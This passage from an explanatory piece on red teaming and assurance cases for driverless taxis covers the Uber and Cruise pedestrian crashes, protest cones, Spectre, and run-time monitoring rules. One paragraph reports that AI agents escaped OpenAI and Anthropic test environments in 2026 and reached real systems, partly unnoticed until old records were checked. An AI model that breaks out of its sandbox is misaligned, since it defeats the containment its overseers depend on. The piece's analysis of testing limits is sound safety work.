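However, the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, and nobody changed them in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. The method therefore suits the refund agent's ordinary emails better than emails from a fraudster who studies each refusal. The largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, whereas widely used models answer billions.

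### Where the evidence goes

In an assurance case, each result supports a different part of the argument. For the taxi, four of the parts might be:

| What the company has to show | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits match conditions inside the ring road | traffic and weather records | cyclists swerve more often than recorded |
| The simulated taxi behaves like the real one | repeated trips on a test track | the real brakes respond more slowly |
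| Failures within the limits are rare enough | random trips and weighted adversarial trips | an error in the traffic model |
| Attackers would need more effort than the company assumes they have | the red team's report | somebody publishes a better attack |

A red team's clean report belongs mainly in the last row. It can't make up for missing traffic records, because the team worked within the limits and had no reason to question them. If the first row is wrong, the weighted estimate in the third is wrong too, however many trips the company ran. The case should also include the failures that the red team found and the blue team repaired, because they show that the search worked and because a taxi that needed 40 repairs probably has more faults left than one that needed two.

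### After a repair

Every repair creates a new version of the software, and the earlier results apply only to the old one. The formula for clean trips is valid only if the system stays the same throughout. If the taxi fails on trip 200 and the engineers repair it, they can't add the 199 clean trips before the repair to 101 after it and claim 300 clean trips. Replaying the failed trip shows only that the taxi can now complete that trip. Similarly, the repaired Go programs beat their old attackers but then lost to new ones.

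When a car is updated, engineers can reuse the traffic records, adversary model and simulator from the earlier test. Feng and colleagues suggest also using the earlier version's results to predict which manoeuvres will be dangerous for the new one. This reduces the work of retesting, although an adversary tuned to the old version's weaknesses may overlook new ones. If the engineers can show that a change doesn't affect the driving, for example because it only alters the passenger screen, they can reasonably keep the old results.

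Repeated testing can also produce a pass by luck. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on 300 random trips each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has only a 4.9% chance of completing its trips without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. If the company releases that version and reports only its 300 clean trips, it can't validly claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The assurance case therefore has to list every version the company tested, including those that failed.

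## Failures outside the limits and how to revise them

Every result in the taxi's assurance case depends on limits the company chose before the test. The taxi will eventually encounter something the adversary model left out, as other self-driving cars already have.

### The pedestrian with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk, and the car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

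The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and later a bicycle. After each change it did not use her earlier positions, so it mostly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

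The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

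The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's distraction by a video she was streaming on her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

Uber assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that operators watch the road, despite having evidence against both assumptions. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks ("routinely" in one passage of the report and "occasionally" in another). It trained operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year, although it checked infrequently. A red team that could send a pedestrian with a bicycle across the middle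 of a block would probably have found the failure. The crash record gave much less warning, because Uber's self-driving cars had struck something in only two of 37 earlier crashes and incidents.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to treat jaywalking as a possible goal, keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and brake in an emergency even if this only reduces the force of the impact. The car could also reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. By a rough calculation, braking like this from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h). Uber also put a second person back in each car and limited tests to 25 mph.

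Uber ran the crash data through the new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the woman. But replaying a known failure is weak evidence that the software would avoid other pedestrians.

### A person thrown into the lane

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her for 20 feet (6 metres).

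Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical", according to the company's own investigation, which Koopman (2024) recounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for that investigation and concluded that the taxi could not have predicted it (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

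Koopman is more critical. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision, but its software did not allow for collisions between other road users. When she entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead, immediate braking would still have avoided her. A model driver who needed 0.75 seconds to react would have covered 6.2 of those metres before braking, so whether the first impact was avoidable depends on whether the taxi is compared with that driver or with immediate braking. Earlier, the taxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A red team could have found this acceleration with an ordinary pedestrian and no second car.

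The dragging didn't depend on the Nissan either. The taxi mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to clear the lane, and Cruise acknowledged that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. The adversary model therefore only had to allow a person on the ground in front of the car, however they got there. A team can test that situation in an afternoon by putting a dummy under the bumper, without listing every way a person could end up there.

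California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations everywhere two days later. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), pulling over after such a collision could increase the risk of injury. The recall covered 950 systems, and NHTSA (2023) records that Cruise had sent a software update to its supervised test cars. Cruise said that, with the update, the taxi would have stayed where it was after the 2 October collision. The recall concerned the taxi's behaviour after a collision, so it did not deal with the failure to anticipate one.

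Regulators can't ask for wider limits if they don't know what happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, but the staff who briefed state and federal regulators that day did not mention it. They relied on a video, and poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that any employee intended to mislead the regulators.

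### Cones on the bonnet

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This attack scores at most 1 point on the vehicle standard's scale of attack potential, because it takes seconds and requires only a cone and a taxi that has stopped within reach.

The taxi company's example attacker model includes the goal of making the taxi block traffic. It permits changes to roadside objects but no force against the car, so it is unclear whether the red team may put a cone on the bonnet. A slightly wider or clearer limit would have included this trick, but software alone may not be able to fix the problem, because a taxi that drives off with an unexpected object on its bonnet might one day drive off with a person on it. The company may do better to send someone to remove the cone quickly.

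### Limits that nobody chose

The company at least knows that it excluded force against the car. Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws John Launchbury raised at the 2019 workshop, exploited something the usual description of a processor left out.

To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need and runs them early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, and according to its official description nothing has happened. But data that it fetched in the meantime stay in the cache, a small and fast memory. During a wrong guess, an attacker can make the processor read a secret number, say 83, and fetch item 83 from a list of 256. The processor then discards the secret, but item 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 items and learns the number from the one that arrives fastest.

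A proof that one program can't read another's memory may be correct for a processor's official description and still fail to protect that memory on a real chip, because the description covers what the processor calculates but not how long each step takes. A red team that attacked only a model built from this description could have searched for years without finding the flaw. To find it, the team would have needed permission to measure timing on the chip itself. Manufacturers and software developers responded by changing processors, operating systems and other programs, and some of these changes made computers slower.

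The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 broke the tests' assumption that the agents could not reach real systems. Attacking the barrier around the test beforehand might have checked this assumption, but giving the agents harder tasks would not have. Anthropic's cases were found only in old records, which suggests that nobody checked closely enough during the tests whether the assumption held.

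### How to revise a limit

Suppose the taxi's adversary model leaves out flooded roads because the city normally closes them. The company can manage this assumption in five steps.

1. Record it. Write down the assumption, the reason for it and the name of the person who accepted it. "Roads are never flooded" is hard to challenge without the reason. If the reason is that the city closes flooded roads, anyone who finds one open can show that it is wrong.
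2. Watch for violations. The taxi reports standing water, and someone compares the city's closures with flood reports. A violation counts even if nothing goes wrong.
3. Fall back. A taxi that detects deep water stops before it and asks for help, and the company keeps the other taxis away from low roads.
4. Widen the limit. Let the red team place water of any plausible depth at any low point, since the next flood may be somewhere else.
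5. Test again. The red team searches the wider range and then repeats part of the old search, because a taxi that now avoids water may brake for every shiny patch of road.

The company should also tell the people who rely on the assurance case. Topcu and colleagues want such arguments to keep adapting as their context changes, in a way that everyone affected can see.

### A monitoring rule on the Uber data

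The workshop's safety panel thought it may be impossible to verify that some autonomous systems are safe enough. Humphrey and colleagues record that engineers may then need run-time assurance, which keeps a system's behaviour within safe bounds while it operates. Typically, a monitor checks the complicated main program and switches control to a much simpler one if the system breaks a rule. The simple program might only be able to slow down and stop, but engineers can check it far more thoroughly.

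One assumption is that the driving software correctly identifies objects on the road. If an object's classification changes three times within two seconds, a monitor could slow the vehicle as it would for a pedestrian about to enter the lane. The table applies this rule to the times in the NTSB report.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | 0 |
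| 5.2 | unknown | 1 |
| 4.2 | vehicle | 2 |
| about 3.8 | unknown | 3 |

The three changes happened within 1.4 seconds, so the monitor would have taken over about 3.8 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 72 metres from where it hit the woman and travelling at 20 m/s. With a half-second delay and moderate braking at 4 m/s², it would have stopped in $20 \times 0.5 + 20^2/(2 \times 4) = 60$ metres.

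The monitor would have needed its own record of where objects were, because Uber's software treated the woman as a new object after every change. The rule is also easy to write in hindsight. If classifications change just as often for plastic bags and bushes, the taxi will keep slowing down unnecessarily, and cars behind may hit it. Uber had delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms. Before using the rule, the taxi company should replay thousands of ordinary trips and count how often the monitor would intervene.

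Some violations can't be detected from the monitor's data. If three of the taxi's five speed sensors give matching false readings, the data look the same as if those three were right and the other two were wrong. Launchbury suggested looking for unrelated evidence. In his example, a satellite-navigation receiver reports a position in the United States but every radio station is in Arabic, so the position is probably wrong.

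The fallback needs testing as well. Uber's fallback was an operator who was looking at her phone, and Cruise's was the manoeuvre that dragged the woman. Cruise's taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Cruise's remote staff were connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have taken little time. Stopping can also cause problems, since stranded Cruise taxis had blocked traffic before. The red team should therefore start some trips with the fallback already active and try to make it cause harm.

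### Do revised limits always come too late?

If a company widens its limits after each accident, its red team will always be testing for the previous accident, and the next one will presumably be different. Uber brought jaywalkers within its limits after one had died, and Cruise changed how its taxis respond to collisions after a taxi had dragged somebody.

But a company that writes down its assumptions doesn't have to wait for an accident to revise its limits. Suppose it has assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks, but on one trip in 50 somebody crosses elsewhere. Over 50,000 trips, the fleet meets about 1,000 such people, so the company can revise the limit after the first few harmless encounters instead of after the first death. This works best for common violations. If the violation is rare, such as a person being thrown into the lane by another car, the first case the fleet meets may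 already involve an injury.

A written limit also shows who is responsible for what lies beyond it. For American nuclear plants, the design basis threat leaves defence against some attackers to the government. For the taxi, the record might show that a named manager excluded people lying on the road because they seemed too rare. A manager who has to sign the exclusion may think about it for longer. Koopman similarly concludes from Cruise that developers' opinions about which situations are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering.

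A company can use its limits as an excuse by calling every embarrassing crash "outside the adversary model", so someone outside the company should be able to reject an exclusion. A written list of limits also can't include assumptions that nobody noticed, such as the one behind Spectre.

On balance, the objection is a good reason to look for violations before they cause accidents, but not to do without limits. A company with unwritten limits discovers violations just as late, and after an accident it can't easily tell whether it had dismissed the danger or never thought of it.

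### Testing without agreed limits

The company could also reserve a small part of the red team's time, say four of its forty hours, for tests without an agreed adversary model. These tests would check the limits set on the adversary in the other tests. Failures in them shouldn't count against the taxi, because an unlimited adversary can always make the taxi fail.

The referee would sort each failure after the test. If a bridge collapses on the taxi, the company can leave the case out and record why. If a person lies under the front bumper and the taxi drives off, the company should widen the limits and test again. The people who wrote the adversary model shouldn't make this decision alone, because they may dismiss a good idea for the same reason they originally left it out.

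The red team can't spend the four hours searching within the limits, where a failure is more likely to point to something the engineers can repair. Most of the ideas will probably be useless, and the referee has to spend time sorting them. Managers may also dislike a written list of dangers they decided to ignore, since a court could ask for it after a crash. Rules to protect the public still apply, so the red team can't try everything on open roads.

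In a simulator, the red team can use only what the programmers included, so a simulator that removes pedestrians after a collision can't show a taxi dragging one. The company should run at least some of the tests with a real taxi on a closed track, and invite people who didn't help build the simulator, such as ambulance crews and tow-truck drivers.
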